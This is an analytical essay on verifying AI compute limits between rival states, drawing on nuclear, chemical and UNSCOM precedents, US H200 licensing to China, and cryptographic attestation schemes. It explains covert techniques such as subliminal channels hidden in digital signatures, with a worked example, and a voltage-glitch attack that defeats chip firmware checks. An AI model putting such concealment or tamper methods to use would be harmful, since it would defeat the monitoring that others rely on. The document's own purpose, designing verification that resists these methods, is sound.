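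In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, where tests could be detected without inspectors. Underground testing remained legal, and that same month the United States began preparing a series of larger underground tests. AI negotiators could also avoid inspections by limiting only what satellites can see, such as the size of data centers. Developers would then have the same incentive to move their work into whatever the agreement didn't cover.

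### A monitor on a rival's soil

Khrushchev accepted "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory, even while he refused all inspections. Kennedy's advisers thought the boxes would help but couldn't replace inspectors. The boxes also created a new problem, because a state needed some way to trust data from a machine on its rival's land.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, spent years working on how seismometers placed in a rival's territory could monitor nuclear tests in a way both countries trusted. Ross Anderson describes the hardware in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. The seismometers sat in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete, so they would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. But their data had to travel over lines that the host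 country controlled, and the host could alter it. If the seismometers' owner encrypted the data to prevent this, the host could not check whether the equipment was also sending other information.

The messages therefore had to be readable by the host but impossible for it to forge. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, called this "authentication without secrecy". The machine encrypts each reading with a secret key. The host holds a different key, which can only decrypt, and uses it to read every message before passing it on. In one of his examples, the machine adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together. An encrypted message that the host made up at random would have a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of ending in 16 zeros when decrypted.

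Simmons then found a way to cheat. Suppose each reading has two encrypted versions, A and B, and both decrypt to the same text. The machine sends A to convey a 0 and B to convey a 1. The host decrypts either version, finds the reading it expected and forwards the message. The owner, who knows about the two versions, gets one extra bit with every message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

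Digital signatures made the problem much worse, because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, which gives every message a huge number of valid signatures. Simmons's main surviving example is a scheme by ElGamal. (Another researcher broke his other one within a week of the conference at which he presented it.) The scheme has a public prime number p and a public base w, and the signer has a private key u. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates x as the remainder when w^r is divided by p, and finds a y that satisfies

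m = ux + ry (mod p − 1),

where "mod" means that only the remainder after division matters. The signature is the pair x and y. To hide a number h, the signer simply uses h instead of the random r. An accomplice who knows u can then recover it:

h = y⁻¹(m − ux) (mod p − 1).

In a toy version, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3, and let the message be 10 and the hidden number 7. The signer gets x = 17 and y = 13. To recover the hidden number, the accomplice calculates 10 − 3 × 17 = −41, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 22. The inverse of 13 is 17, because 13 × 17 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 22. Multiplying 3 by 17 gives 51, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 22. The host can verify that the signature is valid but cannot tell that the 7 wasn't random.

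With keys of realistic length, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons's *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993) later called the US government's signature standard "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date".

The accomplice doesn't always need the private key. Anderson describes a cruder method in which the signer tries random numbers until an agreed part of the signature matches the hidden bits. Ten bits would take about a thousand attempts on average, which a computer can do quickly.

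### Ten bits and a thousand silos

Simmons (1998) writes in *The history of subliminal channels* that he made the discovery because of a plan the United States was considering in 1978. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Anderson gives the number of missiles as 100. Trucks would have moved the missiles and dummy loads among the silos at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy all 1,000.

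Each silo would have contained a Soviet sensor that reported either "missile" or "no missile", with a signature that the Americans couldn't forge. The Soviets would have counted the "missile" reports, and the Americans would have kept secret which report came from which silo.

Ten bits can represent 1,024 numbers, enough to give every silo its own. If a sensor knew which silo it was in and could hide ten bits in its signature, each "missile" reply would have revealed that silo's number to the Soviets, who could then have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000. A two-bit channel would have revealed only which quarter of the field a reply came from. But if the Soviets could recognize the same sensor from one query to the next, they could have learned its silo's full number in five queries.

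Simmons writes that the earliest channels could carry only a couple of bits. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the National Security Agency, which had helped design the system, thought his attack would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. Some of the history is uncertain, because a reader of the blog suspected that Simmons had confused the Minuteman with a later missile, the MX. The United States never built the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than to the flaw.

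Anderson writes that a later treaty used sampling instead. The Russians could name 20 silos, and the Americans would open them for satellites to photograph. If the Americans had 1,000 silos, a sample of 20 would contain two missiles on average if they had 100 missiles in total, and four if they had 200. One sample couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases, but repeated samples could, and each would reveal the contents of only 20 silos.

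One way to close a subliminal channel is to use a signature scheme with no random number, so that each message has only one valid signature. Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed schemes proven to have no such channel, with treaty verification as one use. For hardware, Anderson describes "cut and choose", in which one state builds several identical devices and the host takes some apart before choosing one to install. If one device in ten is rigged and the host dismantles nine at random, the rigged one escapes inspection only 10% of the time.

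This matters for AI because a metering scheme would produce far more signatures than a missile field. If each of the 100,000 chips in the running example signed a reading every second for 100 days, they would produce about 8.6 × 10^11 signatures. Ten hidden bits in each would add up to about 1.1 terabytes, roughly a third of the size of a 1.7-trillion-parameter model's weights. A meter on a power cable couldn't send the weights because it has no access to them, but a signing circuit inside the chip might be able to. A requesting state should therefore insist on signatures that don't use a random number if its rival has any part in designing the hardware, even when the requesting state can read every message.

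### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Later negotiators wanted to count warheads as well as missiles, which meant checking that an object presented for dismantling was a real warhead. Measuring its radiation would show whether it was, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead was built.

An information barrier is a locked box between the detector and the inspector. A computer inside the box analyzes the full measurement, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment in the Trilateral Initiative. Their prototype tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount of it. The project ended without any inspections of real warheads.

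The weakness of this method is that both sides have to trust the measuring device. The host fears that it stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. Whichever side supplies the device, the other wants to take it apart, and after a measurement the host is unlikely to let the inspector near it again.

In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* proposed a way to check a warhead without recording secret information about it. The inspector compares the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and detectors count those that get through. The pattern of counts would show the object's interior, much like an X-ray, so it must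 stay secret.

Before the measurement, the host preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring it to an agreed total, say 5,000. If a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector and 1,200 to another, the host preloads 2,000 counts on the first and 3,800 on the second. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000, and the inspector sees a uniform image. If a fake lets 3,300 neutrons through to the first detector, the reading is 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically about 71 (its square root), so an excess of 300 stands out. The preloads vary randomly in the same way as real counts, so the inspector can't infer the pattern from the noise either.

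A dishonest host could choose preloads to match a fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set to use on the template and which on the object. If the host has adjusted one set to suit a fake, the inspector will put that set on the template half the time and see a mismatch. The chance of cheating ten times without being caught is 1 in 1,024.

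The 2014 paper relied on simulations. Two years later, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues showed in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that the method could distinguish arrangements of metal cubes. The protection depends on the host being honest and careful. If the object is a fake, or the host makes a mistake in the preloads, the picture is not blank and the inspector learns something from it. An honest paperwork error could expose an AI developer in a similar way.

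### Managed access to chemical plants

A ban on chemical weapons is harder to verify in one respect, because the same plant can make a pesticide and a nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. Companies and armed forces worried that a rival would use these inspections to look at whatever it liked, so the convention includes rules for "managed access".

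Under these rules, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers before the inspectors come in. It can limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. At a large site, it can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. But a host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

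A mass spectrometer identifies nearly everything in a sample, including a company's secret ingredients. To protect those secrets, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, in which the software reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals. This amounts to an information barrier for chemistry, and inspectors have used it.

Some host countries wanted more protection than the Chemical Weapons Convention gave them. One of the US Senate's conditions for approving it was that no sample taken in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. Congress also gave the president the power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Other governments could reasonably ask for the same exceptions.

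Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared sites, so managed access has a good record in ordinary cases. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments seem to have been reluctant to make such a public accusation without proof. Managed access is therefore largely untested as a way to protect a truly secret site from a hostile and suspicious inspector.

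Much of this would carry over to data centers. Inspectors could count the chips in randomly chosen halls while the operator kept its screens off and its cables covered. Such inspections would help less with a discretionary veto, because the authorizing state may want to know what a model is for, and it can't learn that by looking at shrouded servers.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council set up the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq complied. UNSCOM had few people or instruments of its own and borrowed both from governments, above all from the United States.

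From 1993, UNSCOM built a monitoring system in Iraq that eventually covered more than 300 sites with cameras and logs of electricity use. At first, inspectors drove to the sites to collect the recordings. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to Gellman (1999) in The Washington Post, the American technicians who installed the system were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the relay stations to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. His sources said that UNSCOM had neither authorized this nor benefited from it.

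UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation, in which inspectors carried commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages of the Iraqi units hiding weapons from them. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that US and UN officials confirmed this had gone on intermittently for nearly three years. The same units protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped UNSCOM look for weapons also contained information about his security. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials described this intelligence as a byproduct of the inspectors' work. The Arms Control Association summarized press reports that the intelligence helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

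The evidence for the scanners is stronger than the evidence for the hidden antennas. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed sources, and US spokesmen would neither confirm nor deny his account. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, told Gellman he didn't believe it, because Iraqi technicians were constantly dismantling the relay stations and would have noticed anything out of place. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that early press accounts of American spying through UNSCOM also disagreed about which agencies took part and how.

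According to Gellman, the officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but went ahead because they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely. They also wanted a source of their own that would survive if UNSCOM closed down. An authorizing state could reason the same way about spying through a meter in its rival's most important data center.

Iraq barred the inspectors after the December 1998 bombing. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly, which gave governments less influence over them. But a neutral employee can still install a device without knowing what is inside it.

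Simmons's design relied on the host being able to read official messages, but that wouldn't have exposed the antennas either. The antennas picked up traffic unrelated to the cameras and could have sent it out separately. Some of UNSCOM's own technical staff detected unexplained bursts of radio transmission that coincided with American U-2 flights overhead. A state that lets in its rival's equipment therefore has to look for functions the agreement doesn't mention and monitor every signal that leaves the building.

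### Where the comparison with AI training fails

The warhead methods work partly because warheads of one type are almost identical, so an inspector can compare an object with a template and learn only whether they match. A new training run has no template because it produces a model that doesn't exist yet. Verifying that total computation stays under a ceiling is more like the plutonium test, where the box checks a few agreed properties.

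The nuclear inspector also learns something harmless when the light turns green. The light confirms that the object is a warhead, but the host has already said so, and has usually said that it is about to be dismantled. In a licensing scheme, the rival learns that a training run is about to start, which is valuable information even if the equipment hides everything about the model.

This problem is worse for training runs because they last longer. A warhead measurement is rare and takes hours, and the host can prepare the room. A training run is a long process whose details are the secret, and engineers change the program along the way. If the authorizing state receives a green light every day for 100 days, it learns how long the run took and when it stopped. Delays also matter more for a training run, because a warhead due for dismantling can wait another month with little harm.

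AI training secrets would also be useful to a rival in a different way from warhead designs. Both superpowers already had working warheads, so a stolen design would mostly have shown one side where the other's weapons were vulnerable, or helped a third country build its own. A rival's AI developers could put a better training method to use within weeks. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off was about military weakness, but a state that monitors AI training could also gain commercially.

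AI training is easier to verify than a warhead in one respect. A warhead is a physical object, so Glaser and his co-authors had to build their protocol from neutrons and detectors. Training is arithmetic, and mathematicians already have zero-knowledge proofs for statements about arithmetic. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve researchers, including American and Chinese scholars, also draws on past cooperation. It lists proofs as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

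The nuclear methods also took a long time to develop. Daley notes that an international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Underground explosions shook the ground in much the same way throughout that period. AI developers change their chips and training methods every year or two, so a verification method that took two decades to agree on might no longer fit the chips and training methods in use.

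## What has US licensing of AI chips for China disclosed, and how has Beijing responded?

When Chinese companies want to buy Nvidia's more advanced AI chips, US officials collect information about the buyers before deciding whether to allow the sale. The American seller normally applies for the license, so Chinese buyers give their information to Nvidia or its competitor AMD, which passes it on to the US government. American developers don't need Beijing's approval in return. The license covers a purchase of chips rather than a training run, and the buyer can then use the chips for years on any number of runs.

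### What an application must contain

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and for years officials reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial". In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips. Applications that meet all the conditions qualify for this review, but Washington can still refuse them.

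| What the seller must provide | What Washington learns about Chinese computing |
|---|---|
| The buyer and the number of chips | How much computing power a named company wants to add |
| US sales of the same chip, which must be at least twice the exports to China | Nothing directly, but the rule limits the total |
| Confirmation that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons use | A promise about what the buyer won't do |
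| The buyer's customer-screening procedures | How a Chinese cloud company decides whom to serve |
| A list of intended remote users | Which Chinese organizations plan to rent the chips |
| A description of physical security | How the operator protects its equipment |
| Test results from an independent US laboratory | Nothing beyond the specifications of the chips |

The list of remote users could be the most revealing item, since satellites can't identify them. If a Chinese cloud company planned to rent H200s to ten start-ups, the application would list all ten. That list would become less accurate as customers came and went.

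A condition on trained models comes closer to control over training. If the buyer rents out its chips, the seller must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the license, unless the bureau agrees. A developer wanting to share such a model with a new partner would therefore have to identify the partner to a foreign government. The condition has no stated exception for openly published weights, which several leading Chinese companies release, and it is unclear how the bureau would treat them.

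The seller doesn't have to disclose the size or start date of any training run, the design of the model, its training data or its safety tests. An analyst could use the number of chips to estimate only an upper limit on a run's compute. The H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, so 75,000 of them, running at 40% of their peak for 100 days, would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is three quarters of the hypothetical run in earlier sections. But the buyer might use the chips to serve customers instead, and the application wouldn't show which use was planned.

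The Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will routinely check what applicants certify, "using any methods it deems appropriate". An application therefore gives American officials specific claims about Chinese companies, which they can then investigate.

### What became public in November 2026

The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that a Commerce Department official confirmed in July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications. On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published similar licensing data. According to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Nvidia and AMD had asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and officials had approved nearly 880,000. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips requested for it, while Tencent,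 Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they had asked for.

These figures give a rough picture of Chinese demand. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* estimates that a server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, 950,000 chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts, nearly as much as Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch's database. The 3.4 million chips would add about three quarters to the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates China can already use.

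Real demand was probably lower. Some companies appear twice because Nvidia and AMD each applied to supply them. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals of 75,000 Nvidia chips for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and a similar number of AMD chips for a ByteDance subsidiary. A buyer that expected officials to cut its request also had a reason to ask for more than it needed.

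The companies' names were also informative. Anyone could compare the approved buyers with the Pentagon's list of companies it accuses of aiding China's military, and the four companies above, all now on that list, accounted for about 31% of the approved chips. Many applications also named possible installers of the equipment, Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. New York Times reporters had visited the Chinese offices of two of them and found both empty. Another application, for more than 40,000 H200s, was for a company with ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation for possible chip smuggling. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to that buyer and won't.

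The applications were much less useful as evidence of compliance. Every one stated that the chips were unlikely to end up with someone else, so the statement couldn't help officials tell a safe buyer from a risky one.

The release also shows how weak a promise of confidentiality can be. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, US export control law requires the Commerce Department to hand over licensing information, including applications, when the chair or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee asks for it. The committee's chair, Brian Mast, used the same law to publish the data six months after the latest decisions in it.

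In 2021, the committee had similarly released data on licenses for sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, a chipmaker. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes the bureau's warning that "an arbitrary snapshot in time risks politicizing the licensing process". If Chinese developers had to request licenses for training runs, their plans could become public in the same way. Beijing seems less likely to publish American requests, but it could pass them privately to Chinese companies.

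### From approval to halted shipments

Chinese buyers needed approval from Beijing as well as Washington. In January 2026, Reuters reported that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, starting with three internet companies. In March, Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that both governments had cleared sales and that Chinese orders had come in, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026), but Nvidia had still earned nothing from them.

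By mid-May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to a Reuters report relayed in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. Reuters linked the guidance to changes on the American side but couldn't establish what they were.

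A small number of chips had shipped by July. In August, Tom's Hardware wrote that, according to the Financial Times, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was approving every purchase separately. It was letting small batches into mainland China and steering most of the rest to Hong Kong, which had little data center capacity for them. Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s, mostly for Chinese customers. Those chips would have needed about 625 megawatts, more than the roughly 581 megawatts that all of Hong Kong's data centers had together.

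Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* argues that Beijing built this process to mirror the American one, with case-by-case reviews, quantity caps and conditions on where the chips could go. Chinese companies had to explain the same purchase to two governments, and either could stop it.

Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that this figure covers all Hopper-generation chips, not just the H200. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 77,000 chips, or 9% of the number Washington had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in.

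On 16 November, Washington announced new restrictions on sales to data centers outside the United States that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Applying them will require finding out how much computing power each data center supplies to Chinese customers, so Washington may learn more about Chinese use of foreign clouds than it did from the January rule. China's commerce ministry said it would "take countermeasures to firmly safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but didn't specify them.

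The next day, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* noted that she gave no reason. She also didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips and depend less on American ones. Republic World, carrying a Reuters report, gives this reason for the import restrictions, and Dhar writes that Beijing was eager to promote its own technology. Beijing's actions also fit this explanation, since it barred state-funded data centers from using foreign chips and its caps left most mainland demand to Chinese manufacturers.

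The policy hurt Chinese developers because Chinese manufacturers couldn't make enough chips. In the leaked transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, which the company hasn't confirmed is authentic, he says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. DeepSeek had also tried and failed to train a model on Huawei hardware, Tom's Hardware reports. These problems may explain why Beijing let in any H200s. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference but still rely on Nvidia for training, so small batches of H200s could help with the hardest work without giving Nvidia the whole market.

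China has also publicly expressed concern about hidden functions in the chips. In July 2025, before Trump allowed H200 sales, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The H200 reportedly raised the same concern because it has to pass through the United States on its way to China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the January policy covers only exports from American territory, so chips made in Taiwan must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff.

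American officials did little to ease this suspicion. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes a press release in which the bureau said the laboratory tests would verify the chips' "performance and security". The rule requires the laboratories to confirm the chips' capabilities and functions but doesn't describe a security test, so a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what else might happen to the chips at the laboratories.

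Nvidia has also built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory for advanced chips, but Nvidia opposes this. If the checks became compulsory, buyers would keep disclosing their chips' location after delivery.

Fear of backdoors probably contributed to Beijing's caution, especially over state-funded data centers, but it doesn't explain the rest of the policy well. A backdoor would work in Hong Kong too, and Beijing would hardly have let two of its largest internet companies install thousands of H200s if it had been sure the chips were compromised.

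No published account gives the disclosures in the applications as Beijing's reason for holding back the chips. Dhar describes the Chinese government as "wary of the arrangement", but this could as easily refer to the route through the United States, the tariff or the security checks as to the questions about customers. The order of events also counts against disclosure as the main cause. Nvidia and AMD had already submitted applications for millions of chips by the time Beijing blocked the imports, so refusing the deliveries couldn't undo the disclosure.

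Disclosure may still have played a part. Refusing the chips spared Chinese companies continuing restrictions on who could receive their models, and the unexplained American changes before May could have included new demands for information.

Beijing could turn the chips away partly because Chinese companies had alternatives. They could buy some chips from Huawei, and until Washington tightened its rules in November, they could rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Singapore. A state that needed its rival's approval for the training run itself would have no such alternative. If it found the rival's questions too intrusive, it would have to give up the run or break the agreement.

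## Can a training run be proved compliant without describing it?

An agreement that only caps the size of training runs doesn't need most of the eight fields on the request form. Suppose two states have agreed on a rule-based license with a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer in the running example plans to use 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips over 100 days. It could replace its whole description of the run with one claim:

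total computation in this run < 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The authorizing state needs good reason to believe that a training run complies, and the requesting state wants to reveal nothing else. Ben Harack, who studies the verification of AI agreements, described a general technique for this in Lawfare in 2026. One state runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can verify that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result.

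### How much a yes or no gives away

Information theorists measure what someone learns in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Suppose the authorizing state knows only that the run will use between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and considers every part of that range equally likely on a percentage scale. A figure accurate to 1% then picks out one of

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 231

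possible values, which is worth log₂ 231 ≈ 7.9 bits. A yes or no is worth at most one bit on average. With the ceiling at 5 × 10^26, yes is the likelier answer (about 70%), so the average falls to 0.88 bits. If other evidence had already made the authorizing state 95% sure that the run was small enough, the answer would be worth only 0.29 bits.

After a yes answer, the authorizing state knows the run's total compute to within a factor of five instead of ten. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model could have between 0.9 and 2.0 trillion parameters, whereas the exact total gave an estimate of 1.7 trillion.

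Bits measure how many possibilities an answer rules out, not how much harm it does. An analyst who had narrowed a run's location to two sites would need only one more bit to tell a saboteur where to go. A rival also learns the date of each yes and can combine many answers.

Daley uses "filterability" for monitoring that separates the compliance claim from everything else. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. But he cautions that success in these tasks doesn't establish filterability for a whole agreement whose members include a hostile state. He wants testers to try repeated queries and combine the answers with other data, as an intelligence agency would.

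### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation

A commitment locks in a figure and keeps it hidden until the developer chooses to reveal it. The simplest kind is a fingerprint of the figure. But a fingerprint alone wouldn't hide a number with only 231 plausible values, because the rival could fingerprint all of them and see which one matched. The developer therefore attaches a long random number to the figure and fingerprints the two together.

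A developer can use a hash tree, or Merkle tree, to commit to a long list of records at once. Software fingerprints each record, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains. The developer can later show that a record was on a list of 10,000 by revealing that record and 14 fingerprints, while keeping the other 9,999 records hidden.

Some commitments also let people do arithmetic on hidden numbers. In a scheme by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, the commitment to a figure x is

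C = g^x × h^r (mod p),

where p, g and h are public and r is a random number that hides x. If two chips each publish a commitment, anyone can multiply the two together, and the product is a commitment to the sum of the hidden figures. In a toy version, let p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. One chip has counted 3 units of computation, picks r = 4 and publishes 4. Another has counted 5 units, picks r = 2 and publishes 12. The product of 4 and 12 is 48, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. That is also the commitment to 8 units with r = 6. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could work out the 3, the 5 or the 8.

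The developer still needs a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden total is below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 12 units and the total is 8. The developer commits to each binary digit of the difference, 4, and proves that every digit is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the difference. A total of 13 would give a difference of −1, which in this kind of arithmetic wraps around to an enormous positive number with far more digits than the rules allow.

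A zero-knowledge proof has to meet three conditions. First, an honest developer can always produce a proof that passes. Second, a dishonest developer has almost no chance of proving something false. Third, someone who doesn't know the secret could produce a fake record of the exchange that nobody could distinguish from the real one, so the real record can't contain the secret.

A laptop can prove in well under a second that a sum is below a limit without revealing the sum. Making sure that the chips' figures are true is harder, because if a chip performs 3 units of computation and reports 1, the developer can still produce a valid proof about the wrong total.

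Remote attestation is one way to make the figures more trustworthy. At the factory, the chip maker puts a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it fingerprints its own firmware (the low-level code that controls it) and the program it has loaded. The verifier sends a new random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints, so nobody can pass off an old report as current. If the fingerprints match a counting program that both states have examined, the verifier has some reason to believe the count.

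### Signed reports from existing chips

The cheapest design relies on security features chips already have. The developer runs the counting program in a protected part of the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips, and attestation shows that nobody has altered it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were building such systems to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. A chip maker could also put the counting program in the AI chip's firmware, which is harder for the chip's owner to change because the chip accepts only code the maker has signed.

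What the rival learns depends on where the chips send their counts. If every chip sent its signed count directly to the rival, the rival would have an unusually accurate metering record. If the protected program added up the counts first and signed only a yes or no, the rival would learn that answer and the program's fingerprint. The developer would keep the weights, training data, training code and exact total private.

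Both states would have to trust the chip maker, and this is probably the design's biggest weakness. Whoever controls Nvidia's certification keys could certify a piece of software as a chip and have it sign false counts. Beijing might suspect Washington of ordering Nvidia to do this, and Washington would suspect Beijing of ordering the same from Huawei. The developer also has the chips in its own building, where it could tamper with them. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. A company might not risk its reputation this way, but a government with a well-equipped laboratory could carry out the attack.

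Signed reports need little or no new hardware, so they would mostly require extra software and some processing time. The underlying technology, confidential computing, is already sold to companies that want to keep data secret from their cloud providers. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025 it didn't yet support jobs spread over many AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A 100,000-chip run that both states had reason to cheat on would be a much harder test than keeping a customer's data private.

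### A guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware to do the job of a trusted third party, since rival states are unlikely to agree on a human one. They would add a small "guarantee processor" between each AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor.

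In the running example, each guarantee processor would count its chip's operations and exchange counts with the others over encrypted links. They would then jointly compare the total with the ceiling and sign a statement. Petrie and colleagues give the example "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", which does not include the exact total. The rival would see that statement and the guarantee processor's code, which anyone could inspect. Everything else about the run would stay inside the enclosures.

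The processors would also have to identify which work belongs to the same model. Otherwise, a developer could stop at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, save the weights and start a new run from them the next day with the count back at zero. One option in the proposal is to encrypt the weights whenever they leave an enclosure, so that only other approved devices can read them. The processors could attach the running total to the encrypted file, and the next run would continue the count from there.

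The counts are only as trustworthy as the enclosure, since the requesting state would have years to attack devices in its own territory. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secret keys, and it can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and Aarne think weaker enclosures would be enough to verify past activity, as long as a state couldn't break into large numbers of them without leaving traces. A promise about future activity needs a stronger enclosure, because a state that no longer cared about being caught could otherwise break the locks and keep training.

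Both states would also have to trust the factories. Experts can look for backdoors in an open design, but someone still has to check that the finished devices match it. Petrie and colleagues say the supply chain would need monitoring that satisfies everyone involved. The cut-and-choose inspections from nuclear monitoring could help.

Software updates could bring back the veto. The guarantee processors might require an update every three months, to fix security flaws and change the rules, and block any chip that missed one. If both states had to approve each update, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. They could avoid this by letting chips keep running under the old rules when they can't agree on an update, but then a known security flaw might go unfixed until the dispute ended.

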